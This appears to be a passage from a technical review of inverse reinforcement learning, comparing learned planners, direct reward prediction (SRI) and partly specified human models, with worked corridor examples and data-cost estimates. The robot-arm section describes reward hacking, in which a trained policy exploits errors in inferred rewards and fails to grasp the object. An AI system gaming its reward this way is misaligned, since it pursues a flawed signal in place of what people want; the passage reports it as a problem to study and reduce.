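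Small errors in the observed behaviour can be as damaging as errors in the model. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.01. It takes the better one with probability 0.5025. If every reward changed sign, it would take that same action with probability 0.4975. The two reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, but an observer has to measure the demonstrator's choices to within half a percentage point to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose policy varies continuously with the rewards has pairs of very different reward functions that produce nearly the same policy, even if all reward functions must have the same overall size.

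Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. They measure the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and the actual policy, which is zero when the two agree. They show that when actions are continuous, the demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and the inferred reward can still be badly wrong. Their construction changes the demonstrator's policy only in a tiny interval around each observed action, so that under the true rewards the demonstrator strongly favours those exact actions. The intervals are so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes, but all the observed actions fall inside them.

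A real person is unlikely to have quirks at precisely the points an observer happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. The main one is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward for an option rises, a person who has come to prefer it does not switch back. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not change their mind because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, with a constant c for its strength,

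expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the divergence then halves the bound. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, and the paper includes an example.

The bound is also loose. For an error in the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the size of the error, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the multiplier is 4,000, so the bound allows a divergence of up to 40 for an error of 0.01. A planner that gives a probability of only 1% to the action the demonstrator always takes has a divergence of 4.6. We could not use the theorem at these settings to show that a learned planner is safe to use.

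Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In grid tasks and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew gradually with the divergence. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitation policy into a near-optimal model, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the only unknown in that game was the position of the landing pad, a single number, whereas a 14 × 14 reward map has 196.

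Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data seldom provide, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters a lot without changing what the person wants, while two reward functions with tiny values can have similar parameters but represent opposite preferences. The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's counterexamples depend on the ambiguity that Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption. A more accurate planner is therefore much more likely to help if the rewards have few free parameters.

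Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Shah and colleagues with pioneering the use of machine learning to model people more accurately. They add that any model, learned or written by hand, will be misspecified, except possibly in very narrow domains.

### What a correct bias model is worth

Chan and colleagues tested exact inference with the correct bias, which Shah and colleagues had left out, though in different environments. They used random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. At this size, a program can compute both the plans and the probability of each candidate exactly, so any systematic error comes from the model of the demonstrator. They scored each program by its log loss, the negative logarithm of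 the probability it gives to the true reward function. A program that assigns all 64 candidates equal probability, whatever the behaviour, scores log 64, or about 4.16.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator had a different bias could give a worse score than ignoring the behaviour. Knowing only the kind of bias was often enough to do much better, even with the wrong strength. Inference was also better than under the Boltzmann assumption when the kind was only approximately right, for example when the demonstrator stopped planning after a few steps and the program modelled this as a low discount factor, or the other way round.

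With the correct model, some biased demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than an optimal one did. In one grid, an optimal demonstrator always heads for a distant reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, so the observer learns that square's value. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four candidate reward functions, where an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of log 4, or 1.39. The loss was 1.38 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, but only 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead, about what an observer would score after narrowing the four candidates to two.

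These gains are much larger than anything in Shah and colleagues' results for demonstrators without noise. Like Shah and colleagues, Chan and colleagues attribute this to the brittleness of the neural network. The measure probably matters too, because log loss depends on the whole reward function, while the exact planner was already within 5 points of the maximum percent reward on those demonstrators. Chan and colleagues also made the task easier by giving the program only 64 reward functions to choose from and telling it at least roughly what the bias was. Their results therefore support writing down a likely bias and fitting its strength more than they support learning a planner from scratch.

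### Shah's later assessment

Shah came to a similar view. By the time the paper appeared in 2019, more than a year after he had done the work, he was no longer very hopeful about its original aim of inferring everything a person values accurately enough for a machine to optimise it. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning as they act. He still considered the paper a contribution to IRL and expected some of its robustness to carry over to other settings. But he thought extra information would probably help more, such as the rankings used by T-REX, which learns rewards from demonstrations ordered from worse to better.

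Shah thought it was probably better in the near term to use models of specific biases, because the learned methods needed much better differentiable planners to match existing algorithms. He still believed that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would be a problem only in theory, but he doubted that learning a planner was the way around it. Later networks have partly met the need for better planners, at least in mazes, but they do not resolve his broader doubt about any approach that requires an AI system to have a fixed structure in which a world model feeds into a planner.

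## Predicting rewards directly from behaviour

The known-reward method learns a model of how rewards lead to behaviour and must then invert it to infer rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of data to train a network that predicts rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They call this Supervised Reward Inference (SRI). They first posted the paper in February 2025, and a revised version appears in the 2026 volume of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

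Methods that predict rewards directly from behaviour treat a person's actions as an indication of what they want, whether or not those actions are an attempt to get it. For example, someone who points at a high shelf may want a box put there, although pointing does not move the box.

### From behaviour to reward

For each training task, the program has a set of trajectories, which record what the demonstrator did and identify the task, and a set of states labelled with their rewards. The labels should cover every state that a helper might later reach, including any that the demonstrator did not visit.

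The network has two parts. The first, f, condenses the trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N into a list of 256 numbers that represents the task. The second, g, takes this list and a state s and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average squared error over tasks and labelled states:

E[ (g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s))² ].

In the robot experiments, f processes each trajectory with a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It then combines the results using a much smaller set transformer, which ignores the order of its inputs. Once trained, the network infers a reward function in a single pass, whereas the known-reward method must rerun gradient descent for every new task.

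In the corridor, one training example might be a step left from cell 3, labelled with a reward of 1 at cell 1 and a reward of 3 at cell 7. If the demonstrator is myopic, the network learns from many such examples that a step left is compatible with a large reward at the far end, without having to represent myopia.

### Why the network should predict an average

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of these functions weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI converges to the posterior mean as the number of training tasks grows, and that planning for the inferred rewards then approaches the highest expected total reward achievable from the behaviour alone.

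Suppose the four-iteration demonstrator steps left from cell 3, as it would whatever the reward at cell 7. If that reward is 3 in half of the training tasks and 0 in the other half, the network should predict 1.5. No task has a reward of 1.5, but it is still the right number to plan with. Going to cell 7 and staying there is then worth 6.56 × 1.5 = 9.84, more than the 8.1 for going left. The true total for going right is 19.68 in half of the tasks and 0 in the rest, which also averages 9.84. The two figures agree because a total is a discounted sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

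E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) ] = Σ γᵗ E[ r(sₜ) ].

Squared error matters here because minimising the absolute error would give the median instead of the mean. If the reward at cell 7 were 3 in only 45% of the tasks, the median would be 0, and a helper using it would go left for 8.1. The mean would be 1.35, and a helper using that would go right for an expected 8.86.

The argument also depends on the helper learning nothing more about the reward while acting. If it could first ask the demonstrator about cell 7, it would earn 13.89 on average, with 19.68 in half of the tasks and 8.1 in the other half. But a helper given only a prediction of 1.5 has no reason to ask, because the prediction is the same for a certain 1.5 as for an even chance of 3 or 0.

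The proof assumes that the state and action spaces are bounded and well-behaved, and that total rewards are bounded. The family of networks must be rich enough to contain the posterior mean, but its predictions cannot change arbitrarily fast with the input. Training must reach the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The labelled states must include every state a helper can reach. The behaviour and rewards at the time of use must come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

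The theorem does not establish how many tasks are enough, but its proof bounds the loss from an imperfect fit. If every predicted reward is within δ of the posterior mean, planning with the predictions loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in expected total discounted reward. With γ = 0.95 the bound is 40δ, so errors of 0.05 could reduce the total by up to 2. For comparison, staying forever on a square worth 1 gives a total of 20.

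Even a network that reaches the posterior mean can be far from the true rewards. If a demonstrator acts the same way whatever the rewards are, the network can do no better than return the average reward function of its training tasks. SRI is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the labels supply the normative assumption that behaviour cannot.

### The grid benchmark again

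Schwarzer and colleagues reran Shah and colleagues' grid benchmark with the original VIN code, using 30 trials instead of 10. Each trial had 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for reward inference. The original known-reward method had trained on 7,000 tasks.

The benchmark provides complete policies rather than trajectories, so an adapted version of SRI takes policies as input. Its network is a U-Net, an image-processing network that shrinks a picture and then enlarges it again, and it has no components designed for planning. For every square, the U-Net receives the probabilities of the five actions, the square's coordinates and whether it is a wall, and it predicts a reward for each square.

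SRI scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and had the highest overall average. It matched or beat the known-reward method in all twelve conditions. In the original experiments, the known-reward method had scored about 20 points below the maximum on some demonstrators.

This changes the interpretation of Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning a bias. The labelled policies evidently contain enough information to find the best square, and an ordinary neural network can extract it. The known-reward method therefore lost points because of its particular network and search, not because of learning from data in general.

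The benchmark may also suit an image network especially well. A complete policy is a map of arrows, and the arrows tend to converge on the squares where the demonstrator would stay. If there are several such squares, the one the demonstrator would travel furthest to reach is probably the best. A network could learn this pattern without working out how the demonstrator plans, and mistakes elsewhere on the map would hardly lower its percent reward.

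### Inferring a task from gestures

The second set of experiments used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the harder of the two tasks, the arm has to pick up an object and carry it to a goal whose position varies. The only demonstrations Schwarzer and colleagues gave SRI were gestures, in which the gripper reached towards the goal without picking anything up. They then trained a new policy on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the object's initial distance from the goal the policy had closed, averaged over the episode.

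The policy scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below. They were bound to fail because copying a gesture cannot move an object and these methods had no labelled tasks to learn from.

A new gesture only had to show where the goal was, which takes three coordinates, so it had less to convey than the result might suggest. SRI could learn that grasping and carrying are rewarded from its training data, which covered 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. A fifth of those states came from an arm carrying the object to random places.

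A value iteration network (VIN) would struggle to match direct prediction at inferring rewards from gestures. A planner in the broad sense could include gesturing, but a VIN's layers are built to find routes that collect reward, and gesturing doesn't collect any.

The results also varied a lot between trials. The standard error of the average over 30 trials was 0.051, compared with 0.011 with the true rewards. Twenty-seven trials at 0.91 and three at 0 would produce almost exactly the published mean and standard error. Schwarzer and colleagues do not report the individual trials, but they describe a problem that could cause complete failures.

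The problem is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward function it is trained on. Squared error weights mistakes by how common the affected states are in the training data, but the policy is trained to reach the states with the highest predicted reward, including those where the prediction is too high. In the pick-and-place task, the network also tended to fit the large bonus for success at the expense of the small rewards for gripping, and the resulting policies often failed to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced this by changing the mix of labelled states during training. An imitation method can keep its policy close to the demonstrations, but this does not help when the demonstrations are gestures.

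Two variants avoid the problem by predicting either the position of the goal or the correct action in each state, instead of rewards. On the gesture task they scored 0.790 and 0.791. These scores are not clearly different from SRI's, but their standard errors were only 0.002 and 0.003. Both variants need labels that are harder to obtain outside a simulator, because someone has to know how the goal determines the reward, or what the robot's joints should do at every moment. A policy learned from action labels also becomes wrong if the robot or its surroundings change, whereas a reward function can be used to train a new policy.

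SRI worked well with demonstrators who were consistently wrong. In one test, the arm had to reach a goal, but the demonstrator circled around the goal's mirror image. SRI scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 using the true rewards. Random errors did more harm because they destroy information about the goal, which remains recoverable from consistent errors as long as different goals lead to different behaviour. Noise could be informative in Shah and colleagues' grids because the program was given the exact probability of every action, whereas the robot network was given only a limited number of noisy attempts.

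### Is learning a planner the bottleneck?

Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that SRI did better on the grids because it avoids a problem with the known-reward method, in which errors in the learned planner can mislead the search for rewards. SRI has no built-in knowledge of planning, but they suggest that 5,000 examples may be enough to make up for this.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it because SRI differs from the known-reward method in architecture as well as direction. A U-Net can relate distant squares in a few layers, whereas information in the ten-iteration VIN travels one square at a time.

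The two methods also use the training rewards differently. The U-Net trains on maps in which only seven squares matter, so it learns to produce maps of that kind. The known-reward method trains its planner on the same maps, but its later search for rewards doesn't use what those maps have in common, so it can settle on an unlikely map. Some of SRI's advantage may come from having learned what a typical reward map looks like, and a suitable penalty could add the same information to the search.

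Shah and colleagues' results count against the broader claim that learning a planner and then inverting it must work badly. With an exact planner in place of the VIN, the same kind of search came within 2 points of the maximum on the optimal demonstrator, so the search itself can work. It did as well with the learned VIN on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Where the method does badly, the cause seems to be that the learned planner is inaccurate for certain demonstrators.

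A direct test would compare a U-Net trained to predict rewards from policies with one trained to predict policies from rewards and then inverted by gradient descent. Schwarzer and colleagues do not report this comparison. The closest comparison comes from engineering, where researchers look for a design that will produce a desired result. *Benchmarking deep inverse models over time, and the neural-adjoint method* (2020) trains a network to predict the result of a design, then runs gradient descent on the design from many random starting points. Across four tasks, this method almost always had lower error than the other methods tested, including networks trained to produce designs directly.

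That ranking may not carry over to rewards. In engineering, any design that produces the desired result is a success, but a reward function that reproduces the behaviour can still be wrong. Predicting averages is also a problem in engineering because the design halfway between two working designs may not work, whereas a helper should plan for the average of two possible reward functions. The engineering result does show that inverting a learned model is not a poor method in itself. The random restarts would be easy to add to the known-reward method.

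Evidence from goal recognition, the task of inferring which of several goals an agent is pursuing, instead favours direct prediction. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) reports that networks trained directly on behaviour outperformed symbolic inverse planning in five domains, though it calls the results preliminary. The comparison did not include planners that were themselves trained networks, so it does not test the conjecture either. By contrast, *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark for reasoning about agents' goals and preferences, reports that training a network from scratch on its dataset alone does not work. One of its baselines instead infers goals using a planner and a physics simulator.

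### What a planner could still offer

The main argument for keeping a planner is that it separates how a person acts from what people tend to want. Bayes' rule makes the separation explicit:

P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | r) × P(r).

A planner supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the prior, the distribution of rewards before any behaviour is observed. SRI learns the product of the two factors and cannot separate them, so if the distribution of rewards changes, its predictions will be inaccurate even if the person plans as before.

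Suppose the six-iteration demonstrator acts in the corridor with Boltzmann noise, and the reward at cell 7 is either 3 or 0. The demonstrator steps left from cell 3 with probability 0.25 if the reward is 3 and 0.60 if it is 0. If the two rewards are equally common in training, the chance that the reward is 3 after a step left is 29%. SRI predicts a reward of 0.87, and a helper using that prediction goes left for 8.1. Now suppose the program is used where the reward is 3 in 90% of tasks. After the same step left, the chance that the reward is 3 is 79%, so the correct prediction is 2.36. Going right is then worth 15.5 on average, but SRI still predicts 0.87, so the helper still goes left. If the program had an accurate planner, it could replace the prior.

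This argument rests on probability theory, not an experiment. The known-reward method that Shah and colleagues tested does not use a prior, so it would have to be extended to gain this advantage. Someone who knew the new distribution could also retrain SRI on training tasks reweighted to match it.

Like the known-reward method, SRI also needs the demonstrator to behave the same way at the time of use as in training. If both methods were trained on people who point at the mirror image of their goal and then used on someone who points straight at it, both would infer the wrong goal. In other cases, a learned planner might help detect the change. If someone who used to reach in a straight line starts moving in circles, no reward function will make the planner do the same, and the poor fit would be a sign that something has changed. SRI outputs a reward function for any input and has no comparable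 check built in. The check depends on an accurate planner, since an inaccurate one fits poorly even when nothing has changed.

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* adds that a symbolic planner can provide explanations for its inferences, while it is still difficult to extract an explanation from a neural network. A VIN's inferences are also hard to explain, because its weights need not correspond to any recognisable bias.

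*Mavrl* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines fast, direct prediction with an explicit model of behaviour. It infers a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each type of feedback has a likelihood, a formula for how probable the feedback is under a given reward function. *Mavrl* uses amortised inference, in which a network learns to infer rewards so that the program does not have to start a new search for every task. The likelihood for demonstrations serves as the assumed planner, so a wrong one would bring back misspecification. A sufficiently accurate planner learned from tasks with known rewards could replace it.

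## How much data it takes to fit a planner

Training data for a planner costs almost nothing to generate with simulated demonstrators, but more to collect from people. The cost of human data depends on how many tasks the network needs to learn how people plan, how much behaviour it then needs to infer each new reward function, and how many people can share the work. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

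### What the 2019 experiment used

Shah and colleagues gave each learning method 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. The known-reward method learned the planner from 7,000 of these policies and their rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Shah told Filan that the rewards were known for half of the tasks, but the paper's figure is seven eighths. The near-optimal-start method also used the 7,000 simulated optimal policies, for a total of 15,000.

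Each policy covers every free square of its grid, and at least 98 of the 196 squares are free. The 7,000 policies with known rewards therefore label at least 7,000 × 98 = 686,000 states with the demonstrator's action probabilities.

People produce trajectories rather than complete policies. At 20 steps per trajectory, 686,000 choices amount to 34,300 trajectories. If each took a minute, collecting them would take about 570 hours. A single participant would probably get better at the task long before the end, so the assumption that the planner stays the same would no longer hold.

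### What the conversion ignores

The conversion counts every step as a new labelled state, but people revisit states. In the seven-cell corridor with known rewards of 1 at cell 1 and 3 at cell 7, the myopic demonstrator plans four iterations ahead. Starting in cell 3, this demonstrator steps left twice and then stays in cell 1 for the other 18 turns, so the 20 steps cover only three states.

The myopic demonstrator acts differently from an optimal one only in cells 1, 2 and 3, where the optimal one would go right. If the myopic demonstrator starts in cell 4, it walks to cell 7 and stays there, as an optimal one would, so the trajectory contains no evidence of myopia. But a complete policy always includes the three cells where the bias shows.

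A complete policy also gives the exact probability of each action, while a trajectory shows only the action taken at each step. The noisy six-iteration demonstrator steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.64. After 100 visits to that cell, an observer's estimate of this probability would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A network can combine evidence from similar cells, so it doesn't need 100 visits to each, but it still needs more data than it would with exact probabilities.

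The conversion may overstate the data needed in one respect. All the squares in a grid share one reward map, so 7,000 policies contain only 7,000 reward maps. If each of the 34,300 trajectories came from a different grid, the planner would train on almost five times as many reward maps, and varied rewards help to tell biases apart. But someone would have to know the reward function for every grid. So 34,300 is only a rough estimate, and Shah and colleagues did not test their methods on trajectories.

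### What more data would buy

Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations in every experiment, so their paper does not show how performance changes with the amount of data. A set of 800 might have worked as well, and 80,000 might have fixed the poor results on overconfident demonstrators. Schwarzer and colleagues used the same total when they reran the benchmark, with 5,000 tasks for training, and they also report a single split. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the random seeds and the use of validation data, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of training on 5,000 tasks instead of Shah and colleagues' 7,000.

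The original results weakly suggest that more data alone would not have improved a ten-iteration VIN much. When the demonstrator is optimal, its policies and the simulated ones come from the same planner, so the near-optimal-start method had more than twice as many examples of that planner as the known-reward method. It scored 88.5%, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward method, a difference within the reported uncertainty. However, 8,000 of its examples came without rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data.

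Learning curves do exist for networks that learn to plan optimally. Tamar and colleagues trained their VIN on 35,000 trajectories, seven shortest paths in each of 5,000 grids, which is close to the converted figure above. On 16 × 16 grids, the network reached the goal 98.2% of the time after training on a fifth of the data, 99.4% with half and 99.3% with all of it.

Lee and colleagues used harder mazes and trained on every position in each maze, much as Shah and colleagues trained on complete policies. With 10,000 training mazes, the VIN found an optimal path from 90.3% of positions, and their gated network did so from 97.8%. Increasing the training set to 25,000 mazes raised the VIN's share to only 93.9%, so changing the architecture helped more than adding 15,000 mazes.

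A bias probably takes more data to learn than these curves suggest, because the network can learn it only from examples where the biased choice differs from the optimal one. Wang and colleagues trained on 25,000 mazes with every reachable position as a possible start, and note that this skews the data towards short paths. In a similar dataset from a myopic demonstrator, many positions would be so close to the goal that myopia would make no difference.

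Networks that can represent more biases may also need more data. When Tamar and colleagues gave each iteration its own kernel, as a naive hyperbolic discounter's plan requires, the success rate fell most when training data was scarcest.

Tasks outside a simulator rarely come with a map of the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues also trained a VIN on overhead photographs of Mars, using 10,000 image patches with seven paths each. It succeeded 84.8% of the time, while a VIN trained on half as many trajectories succeeded 99.3% of the time on drawn maps of the same size. Even a planner with a separately trained obstacle detector reached only 90.3% on the photographs, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising steep ground.

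### Learning curves for direct prediction

In their robot-arm experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of states with reward labels in each task. The demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal, even when the task was to pick up an object and carry it. On the same scale as in the gesture experiment, policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.96 at reaching and 0.90 at pick-and-place.

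| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Total labels | Reach | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 32,000 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 3,200,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 1,280,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
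| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12,800,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Adding varied tasks helped more than adding labels to the same tasks. On reaching, 128,000 labels across 1,280 tasks scored better than 800,000 labels across 80 tasks. Pick-and-place needed more labels, but 320 tasks with 1,000 labels each did about as well as the full dataset, which has 40 times as many labels. The standard errors for pick-and-place are 0.05 or more, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.71 is probably due to chance.

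The kind of label mattered even more. The variant that predicts the goal's position needs one label of three coordinates per task. With 80 tasks it scored 0.93 at reaching and 0.76 at pick-and-place, about the same as reward prediction with 12.8 million labels. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking, since a small error in a predicted reward can completely change which policy is best. However, the goal-prediction variant passed its predictions to a ready-made policy that could already move the arm and grip the object, so it did not have to learn those skills from the 80 labels.

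We can't infer from these numbers how many tasks a VIN would need. Direct prediction can learn from 100 labelled states in a task without knowing the remaining rewards. A planner takes the whole reward function as input, so it can't learn from even one of the demonstrator's actions in a task without a complete reward map. Extra labelled states give direct prediction more known rewards, whereas they give a planner more observed choices.

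### Behaviour needed for each new reward

After training, a method still needs to observe behaviour for each reward function it infers. In the grid experiments, it observed one complete policy, covering at least 98 states. For the robot arm, Schwarzer and colleagues set the number of demonstrations according to the demonstrator's errors. They normally gave one demonstration if the arm moved in a straight line to a consistently wrong place, ten if it circled the mirror image, and 100 if it moved partly at random.

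Less data than that can be enough. In a separate test, the arm headed for a random place instead of the goal with probability 0.87 at each step, and the network still performed well with one demonstration. A demonstration lasted 150 steps, so it contained about 20 steps aimed at the goal. This was enough because the network had already learned from 1,280 tasks how to interpret such noisy behaviour.

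An observer can also reduce the data needed by choosing what to observe. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can watch an expert in environments with different transition probabilities. Their method first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward function reliably, then picks the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They report that it needs significantly fewer demonstrations. They also prove a bound on how many demonstrations it needs for the inferred reward to carry over to other environments, and the bound's rate does not depend on how many environments the observer can choose from.

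The corridor illustrates how much this kind of choice can reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose the near reward is 1, the far reward x is between 1 and 5, and the demonstrator is optimal with γ = 0.9. If the far reward is k steps further away, the demonstrator goes to it only if x is above 1/0.9ᵏ. Corridors with k from 1 to 15 give 15 different thresholds, from 1.11 to 4.86. Testing them in order could take 15 observations, but an observer who always picks the middle of the remaining thresholds needs four.

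This saving depends on having the right planner. Suppose x is 3, the near reward is two steps away, and the demonstrator plans only four iterations ahead. The demonstrator goes to the near reward when k is 8, 4 or 2, and to the far one when k is 1. From these four observations, an observer with the wrong planner concludes that x is between 1.11 and 1.23. Active selection reduces the behaviour needed to infer each reward, but not the data needed to learn how the demonstrator plans.

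### Pooling people

If 343 people each provided 100 trajectories, each person would need less than two hours to produce their share of the full 34,300. But because individuals differ, a planner trained on all the trajectories together would describe the group rather than each person.

Suppose students start their papers late 60% of the time on average, and individual students' rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A program that predicts the group average for everyone is typically off by 20 points. If it uses only a student's own record of n papers, its typical error is √(0.20/n), which is 22 points after four papers and 14 after ten. The two approaches are equally accurate at five papers, and averaging their estimates at that point reduces the error to 14 points. A planner network has many weights to learn per person, rather than the single number in this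 example, so one person's data would take far longer to become more useful than the group's.

Pooling can also hide a bias completely. In the earlier example of the step east past a penalty, the overconfident demonstrator values the step at 8.1 and the underconfident one values it at 1.8. If a detour is worth 5, the first always takes the step and the second always takes the detour. A network trained on equal numbers of both, with nothing to tell them apart, does best by predicting each choice half the time. The two consistent biases then look like random noise, which leaves the program with a model that cannot correct either person's mistakes. If most people err in the same direction, as with the planning fallacy, the pooled data still show the bias.

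A compromise would be to share most of the network's weights across people and fit a few separately for each person. The program would then need only enough data from each person to fit those few weights, but someone would have to decide in advance which parts of planning can vary between people.

Kim and colleagues pool demonstrators who all want the same thing, and their method benefits when those demonstrators make different mistakes. They call a reward function wrong by δ if the policy that is optimal under the true reward earns δ less than the best possible total under that function. They prove that if, for every reward function wrong by at least δ, some demonstrator meets their condition for excluding it, then a finite number of demonstrators is enough to exclude all of these functions, but they do not show how large that number is. Learning a shared planner instead requires people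 to make similar mistakes, though they may want different things as long as the program knows what they want.

### Why simulated data is not a substitute

Optimal policies are easy to get because a computer can produce them by value iteration. Shah explained to Filan that the near-optimal-start method finishes training the network on these policies before using any data on human behaviour. The network learns from them how rewards, walls and distances affect a good plan, so it needs human data only to learn how people depart from that plan.

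Tamar and colleagues gave the VIN a similar head start in a task where forces push a particle past obstacles to a goal. They had only 200 training examples, and they set the VIN's kernels to ordinary grid moves before training. On new examples, the particle ended an average of 0.35 from the goal, compared with 0.59 for a reactive network. They do not report results without the head start, so it is unclear how much data it saved. Shah and colleagues likewise did not test whether a network that starts out optimal could learn a bias from fewer than 8,000 policies.

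Simulated optimal policies contain no information about how a particular person departs from optimal planning, no matter how many the computer generates. Training on more of them would make the network a better model of an optimal planner, but could make a bias harder to learn if the program kept training on them alongside a small amount of human data. Simulating biased policies takes no more computation, but someone first has to write down the bias, which learning the planner was supposed to make unnecessary.

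## Partly specified planners fitted to human behaviour

Learning a whole planner may take more data than one person could supply, and writing one by hand risks misrepresenting the person. Shah and colleagues called for combining the two approaches, with researchers specifying what they think they know about human planning and fitting the rest. Evans and colleagues had already done this on a small scale by naming a bias in advance and inferring its strength. Later projects keep a standard planning rule and train one other part of the planner, such as what the demonstrator believes or how far ahead they plan.

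### Choosing which part to train

The planner D takes the true world model w and the reward function r. A partly specified planner breaks D into pieces:

D(w, r) = P(w_φ, r, h).

P is a fixed planning rule, usually the Boltzmann-rational one. The distorted world model w_φ represents the task as the demonstrator understands, notices or remembers it, and h is the number of steps they look ahead. The designer chooses whether to train φ or h and holds everything else fixed.

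A VIN learns all its kernel weights, whereas some of these planners have only one or three parameters to fit. These parameters can also be interpreted. A memory parameter of 0.4, for example, can mean a 40% chance of losing a memory at each step. However, any error the designer did not foresee gets attributed to the reward or to noise. This can do serious harm, since in simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality worsened reward inference by far more than the difference between one correctly modelled bias and another.

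Fixing P also rules out some of the false explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, such as the constant planner. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, argue that the theorem depends on the planning process being unconstrained, and so does not apply when only the rewards and beliefs are unknown. They accept that a weaker ambiguity remains. In the seven-cell corridor, a demonstrator who presses "left" in cell 3 may want the reward in cell 1, or may want the one in cell 7 and believe that the buttons are swapped.

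### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) train the transition probabilities inside the planner. They assume that people plan almost optimally given their beliefs about how the world works, and that their mistakes come from errors in those beliefs. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for a dry road.

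An ordinary method for learning transition probabilities would not work here. It would use records of what each action led to, and those records describe the real world. The program needs to know what the person expected to happen, which it can only infer from the actions they chose. Reddy and colleagues therefore start with tasks whose rewards they know. For each task i they fit a table or network of Q-values, Qᵢ, and for all tasks together they fit a single set of believed transition probabilities. The program minimises

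− Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²,

where πᵢ is the Boltzmann policy for Qᵢ and the first sum covers the observed actions. The second sum penalises Q-values that do not follow from the known rewards and the believed transitions:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − E[ rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ].

The expectation is over the states s′ that the person expects, and Vᵢ is the smooth maximum of the Q-values. The constant ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the program has estimated the person's beliefs, it can hold them fixed and infer their intentions on new tasks. This approach has the same structure as the known-reward method but learns much less of the planner.

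One known task is not enough to identify what a person believes about the buttons. If the only target is cell 7, any button press fits the belief that this button leads straight to cell 7. Tasks with other targets rule out this explanation, because a person who presses the same button to reach cell 4 cannot expect it to lead to cell 7. Reddy and colleagues add an optional restriction, under which the person may confuse one action with another but cannot expect a result that no real action could produce.

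In one simulation, users moving through a 7 × 7 grid with 49 possible targets had the four direction buttons mixed up. The program recovered the mix-up more accurately as the number of known tasks grew, and much more easily when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user steered a point with the arrow keys as if it had no inertia, and overshot the target. The fitted model correctly represented the user as believing that the keys set the point's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration.

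They also tested reward inference on the grid, with the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than a random policy but much worse than fitting the beliefs first. Their own method could in principle fit beliefs without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

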